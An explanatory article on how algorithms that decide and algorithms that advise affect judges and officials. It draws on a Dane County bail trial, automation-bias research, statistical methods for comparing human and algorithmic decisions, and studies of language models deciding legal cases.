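# Algorithms that decide and algorithms that advise: how their effects on human decision-makers are assessed

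## What separates an algorithm that decides from one that advises

Courts, welfare agencies, police forces and employers use algorithms in two roles. Some are autonomous systems, whose output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case, as when a tax office's computer issues a penalty notice that no official has read. Others are decision-support tools, whose output goes to a judge, an official or a manager who makes the final decision. In this field, "algorithm" means any system that turns data about a case into a score, a recommendation or a decision, from a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand to a large language model.

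### One bail hearing, three arrangements

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at the first hearing after an arrest chooses mainly between releasing the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and setting cash bail, which the person must pay to the court before release. This choice does not fully determine who goes home, since some people pay bail at once and others stay in jail on a signature bond because another authority has asked the jail to hold them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines the judge's choice using a trial in which the judge received an algorithm's advice in randomly selected cases.

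Each of these hearings could be decided in three ways. In the human-alone arrangement, the judge decides from the file and the hearing. In the human-with-algorithm arrangement, the judge also has the algorithm's output. In the algorithm-alone arrangement, that output would be the decision. Nobody in Dane County tried the algorithm-alone arrangement on real people, but the researchers had the algorithm's output for every case, so they knew what each decision would have been.

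The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points table for American courts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count by which over 60% of the US population lives in places that use a tool of this kind. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the table uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record. Four of them are used to score the risk of missing a court date: a pending charge at the time of arrest, any earlier conviction, missed hearings in the past two years, and missed hearings before that. Each fact carries points, and the total is converted to a score from 1 to 6. A second score, on the same scale, covers new arrests, and a yes-or-no flag covers arrests for violence.

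These are risk scores, numbers that rank how likely an event is without specifying what anyone should do about it. In Dane County, another formula combined the scores with other information, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. A recommendation explicitly proposes a decision, and it contains a policy choice that a score does not. Two counties could give the same man a 4 for missing court and still recommend different terms for him. If the judge sees the recommendation and decides otherwise, that decision is an override.

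Cash bail is a false positive if the person would have returned to court and avoided a new arrest under a signature bond, and a signature bond is a false negative if the person misses a hearing or is arrested again. Researchers can observe only the false negatives, because they cannot see what a person under cash bail would have done under a signature bond. They call this the selective labels problem.

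The trial's interim data cover 943 hearings without the advice and 948 with it. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues give.

| The formula's recommendation | Judge ordered cash bail without seeing it | Judge ordered cash bail after receiving it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
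| All hearings | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the hearings in which the judge never saw it, and in 75.5% of those in which the judge did. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the advice, which raised it by a net 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Someone who saw only the 75.5% figure might have concluded that the judge was deferring to the formula.

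Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the advice did not measurably improve the judge's error rate. They estimated that the formula alone would have done worse than the judge at anticipating missed hearings and violent arrests, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

### The scale between the two roles

Many systems fall between deciding and advising, and are usually described by their level of automation. This approach comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied operators who remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels from human control to computer autonomy. The six levels of driving automation, from a car with none to a car that needs no driver, apply the same idea.

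A later refinement, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), suits courts and agencies better. It separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A tool that only produces a risk score automates the analysis, while one that also makes a recommendation partly automates the choice, though the judge still makes it. The paper also points out that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. A judge with a risk score in the file still has to think about risk, but must now also decide how far to trust somebody else's estimate.

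The newest scales concern AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's remaining role. In a benefits office that uses such an agent, the official at the lowest level is an operator, who runs the case and calls on the agent for a summary or a search. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant answers the agent's questions while the agent leads. An approver is involved only when a risky step needs a signature, and an observer can only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted these levels to sort agents by risk, with stricter controls at the higher ones.

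Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask for approval before every step, or let a crude one run unattended. This also applies to older tools. Without any change to its numbers, the Dane County formula would become an autonomous system if the court put its output directly into effect.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale from human to machine makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, and he proposes separate axes for the two. A surgical robot and an airbag are both highly automated, but the robot gives the surgeon finer control of the incision, while the airbag leaves no time for human control. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. Shneiderman's objection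 has some force for bail, since two courts could automate the same recommendation but give judges different amounts of control, if one lets them depart from it freely and the other requires written reasons for each departure.

A tool that formally only advises can also come close to deciding in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person formally decides but mostly accepts what the system proposes. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS reads this as deference and gives plausible reasons for it: officials may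 feel unqualified to dispute a complex calculation, or fear the consequences if they override the tool and it later proves right. The Dane County figures are a reason for caution about this reading. Officers who often agree with a tool might have made the same decisions without it, and the only way to find out is to compare their decisions with and without the tool.

### Role model, adviser, partner, delegate

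Levels of automation describe how a person and a machine divide the work. The researchers Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan instead classified machines by their influence on the person. They were concerned with whether machines lead people into unethical conduct, and they distinguished four roles that machines can play.

A machine acts as a role model when people copy its behaviour, as online traders might copy a manipulative strategy without knowing that an algorithm is executing it. It acts as an adviser when it recommends something. It is a partner when a person and a machine pursue a goal together, for example when a student and a text generator produce a fake essay. It is a delegate when a person sets a goal and leaves the machine to carry it out. For example, a shop owner who hands pricing to software may never learn that it has started colluding with a competitor's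 software.

Decision-support tools are advisers in this scheme, and autonomous systems come closest to delegates. Researchers need to answer different questions about each role. For role models, they need to know whether people imitate machines at all, and the evidence for adults is mixed. For partners, much depends on whether the person can shift blame onto the machine. For advisers, they need to know whether the advice changes what people do. For delegates, they need to examine both the machine's decisions and the person giving the instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect on the people who delegate. An agency that automates its decisions has likewise chosen a goal and a tolerance for error, which an audit of the software alone will miss.

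### Why an accurate adviser may not help

The central question about an autonomous system is whether its decisions are good, and how they compare with those the agency would make without it. The agency would otherwise rely on its officials' discretion or a manual list of priorities, both of which also lead to errors.

An algorithm's accuracy is much less informative when the algorithm advises than when it decides. In a hypothetical set of 100 bail cases, a tool would be right in 85 and a judge alone in 80. They agree in 75 cases, and both are right in 70 of these and wrong in 5. In the other 25, the tool is right in 15 and the judge in 10. The judge then sees the tool's recommendations and changes ten decisions to match them. If all ten are among the 15 cases that only the tool got right, the judge ends with 90 correct decisions, more than either alone. If five come from each group, the judge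 still has 80, and if all ten are cases that only the judge got right, the total falls to 70. In all three scenarios the tool's accuracy is 85% and agreement rises from 75% to 85%, so neither figure shows which scenario occurred.

People may also ignore the advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in employment services in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for picking the most promising programme for each jobseeker, and largely disregarded it. Other tools have done well. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-informed student advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the advising and the predictions together, and the advising may well account for much of the gain. Someone who correctly predicts that a defendant will miss a court date still doesn't know whether cash bail, a reminder or a lift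 to the courthouse would bring that person in.

### How people go wrong with advice

Three terms describe the ways in which people misuse an algorithm's output.

Automation bias means following an automated aid when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a writer using a spell-checker might accept a wrong correction to a name even though the letter they are answering spells it correctly, or miss "form" typed for "from" because no red line appeared. Expertise does not fully protect against this bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced readers.

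Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or a prior belief. A landlord who thinks that students make bad tenants accepts a student's low screening score without checking it, but calls the previous landlord when an accountant gets the same score. Averages can hide this, because the landlord may follow the scores about as often as anyone else and still harm students by checking their low scores less often.

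Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. For example, a commuter might go back to her own guesses after a route planner leads her into a traffic jam, even though the planner has been more accurate than she has on most days. People often lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. The definition refers to accuracy because it is sensible to ignore a poor tool. Liu and colleagues mention a widely used hospital model that raised alerts on 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis, a life-threatening condition. A nurse who discounted those alerts would not necessarily be showing algorithm aversion.

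### The kinds of evidence

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) could still call it an overlooked question whether algorithms help people to decide better. Earlier work on judges had relied on observational data or on hypothetical cases in surveys. Researchers now draw on six kinds of evidence, which answer different questions:

- Statistical theory: what can a given study establish when the decision itself hides some of the outcomes?
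- Replays of past cases: what would the algorithm have decided in cases that people have already decided, and with how many errors?
- Controlled experiments: how do people respond to advice that the researcher has deliberately made wrong or unfair?
- Field trials: when officials receive advice in randomly chosen real cases, do their decisions change, and do they improve?
- Natural experiments, which exploit a staggered introduction, a cut-off in the scores or the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient officials: what did the tool change in ordinary use?
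- Official records and inquiries: how did an agency actually use its tool, and who made the decisions?

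## How researchers compare people, algorithms and the two together

The Dane County findings come from a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in final form in *PNAS* in 2025. The method compares decisions by a human alone, a human with an algorithm, and an algorithm alone on a single scale. It needs only a trial in which cases are randomly chosen to come with advice and a person makes every decision. A court can therefore learn a good deal about how well an algorithm would decide without letting it decide any cases.

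### The outcome under release

The method starts from potential outcomes, which are what would happen in a case under each possible decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. If a judge chooses between release on a signature bond ("release" from here on) and cash bail, each defendant has two potential outcomes, Y(0) under release and Y(1) under cash bail. Each equals 1 if the harm occurs, for instance a new arrest, and 0 if it does not. A defendant with Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0 would be arrested again after release but not after cash bail. Researchers can observe only the outcome under the decision the judge made.

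Ben-Michael and colleagues classify a decision as right or wrong using only Y(0). They do this because the judge has to predict what the defendant would do if released, which the PSA is also designed to predict. Combining Y(0) with the decision gives four possibilities, which statisticians lay out in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Judge orders release | Judge orders cash bail |
|---|---|---|
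| Y(0) = 0: no harm if released | True negative | False positive |
| Y(0) = 1: harm if released | False negative | True positive |

An ordinary confusion matrix compares predictions with what actually happened. The people in the right-hand column of this matrix were not released, but the method classifies them by what would have happened if they had been, which was never observed.

### The price of each error

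The two errors rarely matter equally, so the method gives them different weights. The risk of an arrangement is

R = FN + ℓ × FP

where FN and FP are false negatives and false positives as shares of all hearings. The number ℓ is the cost of a false positive relative to that of a false negative, which counts as 1. A lower R is better. If ℓ is 1, R is simply the share of decisions that are wrong. If ℓ is 0.1, ten needless cash bail orders weigh as much as one release followed by a new arrest, and if ℓ is 10, a single needless order weighs as much as ten such releases.

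The value of ℓ expresses how much a community minds each kind of mistake, so researchers cannot get it from a trial. The same person might also choose different values for different harms, such as a high ℓ for a missed court date and a low one for a violent crime. Cash bail burdens a defendant even when it is the right decision, but the basic formula for R sets that burden to zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues also give a general version that can include the burdens of correct decisions.

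A simple comparison of the two halves of a trial, as in an A/B test, would show how the advice changed the number of cash bail orders and the number of new arrests, but not how the two changes were related. More cash bail and fewer arrests could mean that the judge had picked out the right people or had become stricter with everybody. R connects decisions and arrests because it counts each decision together with the outcome the same defendant would have had if released.

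### Outcomes that the decision hides

R is subject to the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) attributes this problem to the fact that researchers have to evaluate a new way of making decisions with records from the existing one. They can fill in the left-hand column of the confusion matrix, but they know only the total of the right-hand column.

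Researchers can be misled when they fill in missing outcomes from similar cases. Suppose two men have the same age, charge and record, and the judge releases one and orders cash bail for the other. The judge has also read a police officer's sworn account of each arrest and may have heard from a defence lawyer about each man's job and family. If those details explain the different decisions, the second man is probably riskier, and a researcher who assumes he would have behaved like the first will overstate the number of needless cash bail orders.

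The rearrest rate among released defendants is also an unreliable guide. A judge can lower it by releasing only the few people who are nearly certain not to be rearrested, and the rate does not show how many others the judge could have released safely.

### Why random assignment reveals the difference

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring only the difference in R between the two arrangements, rather than R for each. For example, in a hypothetical trial, a judge releases 600 people in 1,000 hearings without advice, and the police rearrest 150 of them. In 1,000 hearings with advice, the judge releases 560 people, and the police rearrest 130 of them.

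| Per 1,000 hearings | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives (released, rearrested) | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| True negatives (released, not rearrested) | 450 | 430 | −20 |
| False positives (cash bail, no harm if released) | Unknown | Unknown | +20 |
| True positives (cash bail, harm if released) | Unknown | Unknown | +20 |

The last column is complete even though half of the table is unknown. Because the trial assigned hearings to its two arms at random, each arm should contain the same number of people who would cause no harm if released. Each of these people is either a true negative, if the judge releases them, or a false positive, if the judge orders cash bail. If there are 650 of them in each arm, there are 650 − 450 = 200 false positives without advice and 650 − 430 = 220 with it. If there are 750, the figures are 300 and 320. The number of harmless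 people cancels out when we subtract one arm from the other, so a fall of 20 in true negatives always means a rise of 20 in false positives.

False negatives fall by 2 percentage points and false positives rise by 2, so R changes by −2 + 2ℓ. The advice therefore helps if ℓ is below 1 and harms if ℓ is above 1. Two people who accept every figure in the table can still disagree about whether the court should keep the tool, because they may choose different values of ℓ.

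The table also shows roughly how well the advice singled out people who would be rearrested if released. On balance it led to 40 more cash bail orders, 20 of them for people whom the police would otherwise have rearrested. If the judge had instead picked 40 of the original 600 released people at random, only about 10 would have been such people, since the rearrest rate among the 600 was 25%. False negatives would then have fallen by 1 point and false positives risen by 3, and the extra strictness would have been worthwhile only for ℓ below one third. Advice can also reduce both errors at once, which helps at every ℓ. This would have happened if the judge had still released 600 people with the advice but the police had rearrested only 130 of them.

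Researchers score each hearing 1 if the defendant was released and rearrested, −ℓ if the defendant was released and not rearrested, and 0 if the judge ordered cash bail. The difference between the two arms' average scores is the difference in R, so they don't need a confusion matrix to calculate it. They can also calculate it separately for each type of case, so that a court could give judges the advice only where it lowers R.

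The example has so far ignored chance variation, which matters a good deal in a trial of this size. The fall of 2 points in false negatives has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it could easily have occurred by chance with a useless tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore test, at each value of ℓ, whether the data rule out that one arrangement is at least as good as the other. With 1,000 hearings in each arm, the invented trial would be inconclusive at every ℓ. With 10,000 in each arm and the same percentages, conventional tests would favour the advice for ℓ below about 0.45 and the judge alone for ℓ above about 2.8, and would be inconclusive in between. Reporting results across values of ℓ is more useful than giving a single verdict, because readers can look up the answer for their own ℓ.

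### Limits on what can be known about the algorithm alone

The trial has no arm in which the algorithm decides, so researchers cannot use the subtraction to assess the algorithm alone. They can still compare its recommendations with the judge's decisions. The next table groups the same invented hearings by recommendation.

| Recommendation | Without advice: released (rearrested) | Without advice: cash bail | With advice: released (rearrested) | With advice: cash bail |
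|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release (520 per arm) | 460 (100) | 60 | 490 (110) | 30 |
| Cash bail (480 per arm) | 140 (50) | 340 | 70 (20) | 410 |

If the algorithm replaced the judge in the hearings without advice, the decision would stay the same in 800 of them, so it does not matter that some of their outcomes are hidden. In another 140, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail. The outcomes of these releases are on record, and the algorithm would have avoided 50 false negatives and added 90 false positives.

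In the remaining 60 cases, the algorithm recommended release but the judge ordered cash bail, so nobody saw what these people would have done if released. Anywhere from none to all 60 of them might have caused harm. At ℓ = 1, the algorithm alone could therefore be anywhere from 2 percentage points better than the judge to 10 points worse.

The other arm narrows this range. With advice, the judge released 490 of the 520 people for whom the algorithm recommended release, and the police rearrested 110 of them. In such a group, then, at least 110 people would cause harm if released, and at most 140 would, if all 30 under cash bail are dangerous. Random assignment makes the group of 520 in the first arm comparable. The judge there released 100 people who were then rearrested, so between 10 and 40 of the 60 whose outcomes were not observed would have caused harm. At ℓ = 1, this puts the algorithm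 between 0 and 6 points worse than the judge. It is certainly worse for any ℓ above 1 and certainly better for any ℓ below one seventh. Between those values, the trial cannot show which is better, however many hearings it includes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that limits of this kind, called bounds, are the tightest the design allows without further assumptions. In the example, the distance between the bounds is (1 + ℓ) times the share of hearings in which the algorithm recommends release and the outcome remains unknown after combining the arms, here 30 in 1,000. The bounds are therefore narrow when the judge usually releases the people for whom the algorithm recommends release. Releasing people against the algorithm's recommendation does not widen the bounds, because their outcomes are then observed. Using more recorded facts about each case can narrow the bounds further but makes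 them harder to estimate.

Narrow bounds do not mean that an algorithm is good. A rule that recommended cash bail for everyone would have no unseen releases, so the trial would show exactly how much better or worse it was than the judge. The method can assess any rule that researchers can apply to the files, including one that did not exist when the trial took place. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to assess both the PSA and Llama 3, an openly available language model.

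They also propose a cautious rule, under which a judge would simply follow the recommendation only in types of cases where the algorithm has the lower R even if the unseen outcomes are as unfavourable to it as the data permit. This places the burden of proof on the algorithm, which seems reasonable for a system that has never decided a real case, but judges could end up passing over an algorithm that is in fact better.

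### Three assumptions behind the comparison

The design requires no assumptions about why judges decide as they do. They can act on a defendant's manner, a lawyer's remark or a bad mood, and the subtraction is still valid, because only the provision of advice has to be random. Where no trial exists, researchers can apply the same formulas to ordinary records if they assume that advice was provided effectively at random among cases with the same recorded facts. The method also relies on three other assumptions, none of which random assignment of the advice guarantees.

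#### Advice works only through the decision

The advice must affect the outcome only by changing the judge's choice between release and cash bail. This condition could fail if the judge tells the defendant about the recommendation, an example given by Ben-Michael and colleagues. A defendant who learns that an official formula predicts he will miss his hearing may try harder to attend, so the advice would change his behaviour under release even if it didn't change the judge's decision.

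Other conditions of release are more likely to cause problems. Judges in Dane County can also order defendants to be monitored, take drug tests or stay away from a particular person, and Ben-Michael and colleagues leave these orders out of their analysis. Suppose that in the invented trial the advice also prompted the judge to have some released defendants monitored, and that monitoring prevented 10 rearrests. Without it, 140 of the 560 released people would have been rearrested and 420 would not. The advice's true effect on the choice of whom to release would then be 1 point fewer false negatives and 3 points more false positives, so it would improve that choice only for ℓ below one third, instead of below 1. The 10 prevented rearrests would be a real benefit, but the method would wrongly count them as a result of better bail decisions.

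#### Cases do not affect each other

The comparison assumes that the decision in one hearing does not depend on whether earlier hearings came with advice. To make this more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues use only each defendant's first arrest during the trial, so that no defendant appears in both arms. But a judge who has seen the formula's advice for months may still start to apply the formula in hearings without advice.

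#### Only the outcome under release matters

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe this third assumption as an important limitation of their framework. Whether a decision was right may depend on both potential outcomes, but R uses only one. Suppose two defendants would each commit a new offence if released. Cash bail would prevent the first man's offence, but the second would pay the bail and offend anyway. R counts cash bail as correct for both, even though it would prevent only the first man's offence.

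The opposite case, in which cash bail causes the harm it was supposed to prevent, is worse. A woman who would have stayed out of trouble if released may lose her job because she cannot pay the bail, and then steal. R counts this as no more serious than any other false positive.

Several of the same researchers had already tried to use both outcomes in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. They divided defendants into preventable cases, who offend only if released; risky cases, who offend under either decision; and safe cases, who offend under neither. The woman in the example fits none of these groups. Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, since that would require seeing both outcomes, so the analysis needed stronger assumptions about the judge's decisions. The researchers had to check how much their results would change if the judge had acted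 on information they did not have. The 2025 framework needs fewer assumptions because it does not make these distinctions.

### Losses that depend on both outcomes

A loss measures how bad a decision is in a given case. A standard loss depends only on the decision and the outcome that followed. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) addresses this limitation by allowing the loss to depend also on what would have happened under the alternatives. For example, a medical loss based on "do no harm" is greater for killing a patient who would have lived without treatment than for failing to save one who needed it.

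Some statisticians doubt that such losses make sense. According to *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), a companion paper, Gelman and Mikhaeil have objected that they break the axioms of classical decision theory and can lead to money pumps, cycles of preferences that would let someone charge a person for a series of trades that ends where it began. Sawant and Stensrud have similarly objected that a person with these losses may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. The paper replies that these contradictions arise only if the preferences are assumed to concern visible results alone. A judge who minds a preventable crime more than an unpreventable one will seem inconsistent to an observer who records only that a crime took place. If the preferences also cover what would have happened otherwise, they satisfy the axioms. This addresses the objection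 that the preferences are incoherent, but not whether anyone can measure the quantities involved.

It is often impossible to tell whether a treatment harms some patients while helping others. Suppose that half of all patients would survive with a drug and half would survive without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have lived. Even a perfect trial would produce the same figures in both cases, but the difference matters greatly to a doctor who follows "do no harm".

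Koch and Imai prove that researchers can determine from data the difference in risk between any two decision rules if and only if the loss is additive. An additive loss has a separate term for each potential outcome and no term that links a combination of outcomes to the decision. "Do no harm" does not meet this condition because its extra penalty applies only to patients who would die with the treatment and live without it, but R does because it uses only Y(0).

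The result helps only a little when there are two options, because Koch and Imai show that every additive loss ranks decision rules in the same order as some standard loss, which uses only observed outcomes. For R, that standard loss is the scoring rule given earlier: 1 for a release followed by a rearrest, −ℓ for a release without one, and 0 for cash bail. Researchers could add a penalty for every new arrest after cash bail, but they could not separately penalize the arrests that cash bail caused.

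Additive losses are more useful when there are three options. If a judge can order release, supervision or detention, an additive loss can include a penalty for detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble under supervision, which a standard loss cannot. It still cannot include an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, because that penalty depends on the combination of outcomes under release and supervision.

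The obstacle disappears for yes-or-no outcomes if a stricter decision never causes a harm that a milder one would have avoided, because every counterfactual loss is then additive. This is a strong assumption for bail, since it rules out cases like that of the woman who lost her job. Koch and Imai's results also require decisions to be as good as random among people with the same recorded facts. Judges who read sworn accounts and listen to lawyers do not decide that way. The trial design of Ben-Michael and colleagues has the advantage of not requiring this second assumption.

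## Tests of algorithms that act alone

Few courts have run an experiment like the one in Dane County, but most keep years of records. Researchers can use these records to work out what an algorithm would have decided in past cases. This is called a replay. A replay costs little and affects no defendants, but it is subject to the selective labels problem.

### Replaying bail decisions

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) simulated how an algorithm would have decided past bail cases in New York City. They trained it on arrests between 2008 and 2013 to predict whether a defendant would fail to return to court, based on the defendant's age, charge and record. New York law required judges to consider only this risk, so "crime" in the paper's main figures means a missed court date.

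Courts can't observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court if released. Researchers have addressed this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Courts schedule judges without knowing whom the police will arrest that day, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse see a similar mix of defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. Strict judges release 80, and 14 miss court. The strict judges' ten extra detentions would have prevented four missed court dates.

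The researchers then take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judges released and calculate what would have happened if the ten with the highest risk predicted by the algorithm had been jailed. Because all ten were in fact released, the researchers can check court records to see whether each one missed court. If seven did, jailing the ten would have cut the number of missed dates from 18 to 11. The strict judges cut it only to 14 with the same number of people in jail.

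This comparison requires no guesses about outcomes, because the algorithm can jail only people whom lenient judges released, and their behaviour is on record. It cannot release people whom those judges jailed, so the comparison tests a lenient judge followed by an algorithm. This differs slightly from testing an algorithm that decides every case from the start.

The paper's best-known figures come from a broader simulation, in which the algorithm ranked every defendant by risk and the court released people from the lowest risk upwards. By this estimate, New York could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. The simulation also needs outcomes for jailed defendants, which Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from released defendants with similar records. This can make an algorithm look better than it is if judges had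 good reasons for jailing people that the records don't show. The comparison between lenient and strict judges is a useful check on this step, and it also favoured the algorithm.

A judge may also care about outcomes that the algorithm does not predict. Fewer missed court dates would not justify releasing more violent people or jailing more Black defendants. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the court could have achieved these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

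The judges' disadvantage is surprising, since they saw the defendant as well as everything in the file. To investigate it, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. Following its predictions would have produced better results than the judges' actual decisions did. Such a model captures what a judge does consistently and leaves out what varies from day to day, such as the effects of a bad mood or a reaction to someone's appearance. Judges may well learn something useful from seeing a defendant, but in these data they lost more through inconsistency than they gained from the extra information.

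### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, the algorithm's output is the decision. A real court would more likely give that output to a judge, and the result would then depend on which recommendations the judge overrode. Old records cannot show this, because none of the judges in them was responding to a recommendation. The 24.7% is therefore an estimate for an autonomous system. Judges who received the algorithm's output as advice could do better if they overrode it only when it was wrong.

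The estimate also applies to only one algorithm in one city. In Dane County, the formula would probably have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone. New York has since abolished cash bail for most lesser charges, so the same algorithm would now be used for a different set of decisions. Accurate prediction also does not make the rule behind a decision lawful. Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, Robodebt, failed because its method of calculating debts had no legal basis.

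### Judges and language models on the same case

Replays work for bail decisions because a defendant either comes back to court or doesn't, but no later event shows whether an appeal court interpreted a statute correctly. To test language models on legal interpretation, researchers have given them cases that human judges had already decided in an experiment.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The four versions of the case file varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or departed from it. Researchers can compare the versions to see what influences a decision without knowing which decision is right.

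The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. They concluded that it was a formalist, a judge who applies the legal rules and disregards everything else. The sample of judges was small, with about eight for each version of the file.

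The same two researchers later tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on a dispute about which state's law applied. In some versions a firm rule governed the question, and in others a looser standard left more to the judge. GPT-5 followed the law in every version and was, if anything, more formalist than the older model. The judges made errors even when they had a firm rule to apply.

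Other work suggests that "formalist" is too simple a description. A rule's text can differ from its purpose. If a café bans dogs to keep its floor clean, a guide dog with clean paws breaks the rule's text but hardly its purpose, while a muddy pet pig defeats the purpose without breaking the text. In five experiments, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that at least some language models respond to text and purpose in broadly the same way as people. The pattern held for new stories and when the wording of the instructions changed.

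This is compatible with the war crimes result, because a model could take account of a rule's purpose, which is a legal consideration, and still ignore sympathy for a defendant, which usually isn't. The stability of models' answers is less certain. When the legal scholar Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to ChatGPT, each in 2,000 different phrasings, the answers varied with the phrasing. The result of an experiment that uses a single prompt may therefore depend as much on the prompt's wording as on the model.

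Averages can also hide a difference in spread. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's views of what is reasonable with the answers of language models. The models' answers clustered tightly, unlike the people's, which varied widely. On 19 questions, the models reliably tended to answer higher or lower than people. The gap was extreme on only four of these, meaning that a randomly drawn model answer would be higher than a randomly drawn human answer at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time.

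The narrow spread would matter a good deal if courts used one model everywhere, because they could all repeat the same error without anybody noticing. Judges who disagree will get some cases wrong, but they will not all make the same mistake, and their disagreement may alert a higher court to a hard question.

### Agreement with judges and correctness

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) scored models by how closely their criminal sentences matched those of human judges. Because the correct sentence is unknown, the study used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges themselves did, and the study took this to suggest that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

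This argument has some merit. Suppose five judges sentence the same burglar to 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months. The average sentence is 24 months, and the judges differ from it by 7.2 months on average. A model that always gave the average would be no further from the right sentence, whatever that is, than the judges are on average, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

A model that only comes close to the average has no such guarantee. Suppose it gives 26 months. If the right sentence is 24 months, the model is off by only 2 months and is much more accurate than the judges. If the right sentence is 12 months, because judges in this court are generally too harsh on burglars, the model is off by 14 months and the judges by an average of 12. The model is then less accurate than the judges, even though it is much closer to their average than they are. A benchmark made from judges'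 decisions cannot reveal an error that the judges share, and a model trained on legal texts may well have learned the same error.

The war crimes case has the opposite problem, because GPT-4o's disagreement with the federal judges about what mattered does not make it wrong. The choice between the model and the judges depends on whether one thinks that sympathy has no place in an appeal or that judges notice injustices which precedent overlooks. A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, similarly said that the judges' behaviour could be a failing or a form of wisdom.

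An exam comes closer to testing correctness, since examiners can assess the reasoning as well as the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had language models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. A committee of judges and members of the chamber assessed the answers. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning, and the committee would have disqualified one of them. A judge remarked that another model's answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully." A language model also graded the answers, but its assessments differed substantially from the committee's, so it would have been a poor substitute for human examiners.

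The exam and the GPT-5 experiment support different conclusions, partly because the tasks differ. Choosing between two states' laws is a narrow question with a definite answer under a firm rule. Writing a judgment requires identifying the relevant facts and explaining why one provision outweighs another. The GPT-5 result offers some encouragement to a court that wants to automate small, rule-bound rulings, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a full judgment.

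Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that courts should use AI to support human judges rather than try to replicate them. That may be sensible, but their experiment did not test it, because no judge saw GPT-4o's opinion before deciding. Formalist advice from an AI might remind a sympathetic judge of the precedents, or the judge might ignore it.

### People who delegate to a machine

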